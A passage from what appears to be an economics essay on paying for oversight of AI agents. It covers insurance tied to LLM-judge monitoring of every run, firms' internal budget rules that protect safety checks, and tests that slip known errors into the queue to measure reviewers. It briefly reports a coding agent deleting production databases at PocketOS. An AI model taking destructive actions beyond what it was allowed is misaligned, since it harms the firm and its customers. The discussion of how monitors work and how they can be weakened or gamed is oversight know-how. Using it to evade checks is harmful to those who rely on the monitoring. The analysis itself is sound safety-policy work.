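If the insurer can't check whether a start-up has the monitor, it charges $10,000 either way, and neither start-up buys the monitor. Insurance then makes the larger start-up less careful, since without insurance it would have bought the monitor under either liability rule.

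The smaller start-up is also unlikely to buy insurance voluntarily, because 70 percent of its premium would pay for harm that it could otherwise leave to the victims. A government could make insurance compulsory or require firms to have a minimum amount of money. But Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that these requirements can keep firms with few assets from doing worthwhile work.

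Insurers can verify a safety device more easily than human behavior. Software can record whether an LLM judge examined each run, but it can't easily show whether a reviewer read a refund request before approving it. Insurance would therefore probably protect automated monitoring better than human review. An annual audit wouldn't be enough, since a manager could switch off the judge a week later. The insurer could instead refuse to pay for harm from any run the judge hadn't examined.

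Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, aims to monitor every agent a client runs, block bad actions before they happen and cover the remaining risk with its own money. This would solve the problem of checking, and a client presumably couldn't stop the monitoring without losing its cover. But Harbor has just raised only $10 million, so a few large claims could leave it judgment-proof too, unless a bigger insurer backed it.

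Few firms have insurance for their agents. Of the 70 security leaders who answered BCG's question about it in March 2026, about ten were using or piloting it, with at most seven of those using it. Another 44 percent had it "on radar", and 41 percent said it didn't apply to them. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally, whose company plans to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI risk, also says most companies haven't bought AI-specific policies.

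Ordinary insurance policies may not help either. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that AI exclusions are spreading through general and professional liability insurance. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted production databases at PocketOS Software. *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) uses the case to show how unclear a company's cover can be.

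Losing insurance could make the retailer more careful, because it would have to pay for its agent's mistakes itself. But if a start-up with little money lost its insurance, the victims would bear more of the harm. Allen (2026) argues in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that the US government should help build a market for AI insurance. But slower adoption would have some benefit for safety, because it would reduce exposure to agents' mistakes.

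Insurers could also reward the wrong work. According to Hinton, standard cybersecurity controls didn't help in 92 percent of AI incidents. If that is even roughly right, a discount for following the usual cybersecurity checklist would do little to make agents safer.

### Budget rules inside the firm

A company can also make its own rules about what managers may cut. Without such rules, managers often cover an overrun with money from other work. IDC found that, among firms that had exceeded their agent budgets, roughly half had deferred other important IT projects and 43.1 percent had reduced headcount. IDC didn't report whether the people who left had been checking agents.

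The simplest rule reserves a fixed share of spending for safety. The retailer's planned safety bill of $20,930 is about 35 percent of its planned running costs of $60,000, so it might reserve 35 percent. If running costs double to $120,000, the safety budget rises to $42,000, although the same checks cost only $25,530. If token prices fall and running costs drop to $30,000, the safety budget shrinks to $10,500, which doesn't cover the $14,000 the retailer spends on human checks. Under this rule, the safety budget follows token prices rather than the harm the agent could do. Protecting a level of coverage, such as checks on half of all refunds, avoids this problem.

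A protected share also needs someone to enforce it. In 2023, OpenAI promised a research team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, to work on controlling AI systems smarter than people. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received close to that amount. OpenAI disbanded the team that month. The team did research at a developer rather than monitoring at a deployer, but its case shows that a company can announce a share without delivering it.

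Charging safety costs to each run makes safety funding rise with exposure to risk. The retailer could charge the manager's department about 10 cents per conversation for the LLM judge and the staff checks that follow its alarms, plus $1 per refund for human review. If she moved 8,000 refunds a month to a web form, she would save $8,800 a month in safety charges. However, she must owe the charge even when a check is skipped, or she would have the same reason to drop the check as before.

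A contingency reserve gives the manager time to find a better solution than cutting safety checks. With an overrun of $60,000 a month, a reserve of $180,000 would last three months, long enough to build a cascade or test a cheaper model properly. The reserve can't cover a lasting increase or an extreme integration overrun. The earlier evidence that slack helps software teams is about reserves of time rather than money.

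The company can also give control of safety checks to someone outside the project. IDC recommends a single accountable owner for each agent's spending. If that person also controls the monitoring, they can offset a cost overrun by cutting safety checks. A separate safety owner with their own budget could refuse to make those cuts.

NASA tried a version of this. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, the official investigators recommended an independent engineering authority, funded by headquarters, with no responsibility for the shuttle program's schedule or costs. NASA set one up, and the shuttle flew 22 more missions without a fatal accident before it retired in 2011. This is weak evidence that the authority helped, because NASA also made many other changes. The shuttle had lost two crews in its first 113 flights, and even at that rate it would have had about a two in three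 chance of completing 22 flights safely.

Critics could object that fixed safety budgets pay for paperwork instead of protection. A department that has to spend $42,000 on safety when its checks cost $25,530 can easily spend the other $16,470 on policies, training certificates and consultants' reports. IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, warns that companies point to an organizational chart as proof of human oversight. It recommends looking for a named reviewer, the events that should make that person step in, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

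This objection works well against protecting a sum of money, but much less well against protecting a result. The retailer could make it a rule to slip 50 refunds with known errors into the review queue each month, as suggested earlier, and require reviewers to catch at least 35. At $2 a check, this would cost $100. Careful reviewers would find about 40, and hurried ones about 20. The manager could still look for cheaper ways to review refunds, but she couldn't hide a large drop in quality. Someone outside her department should choose the errors and set the target, because otherwise she could make the test easier in a month when she needs the money.
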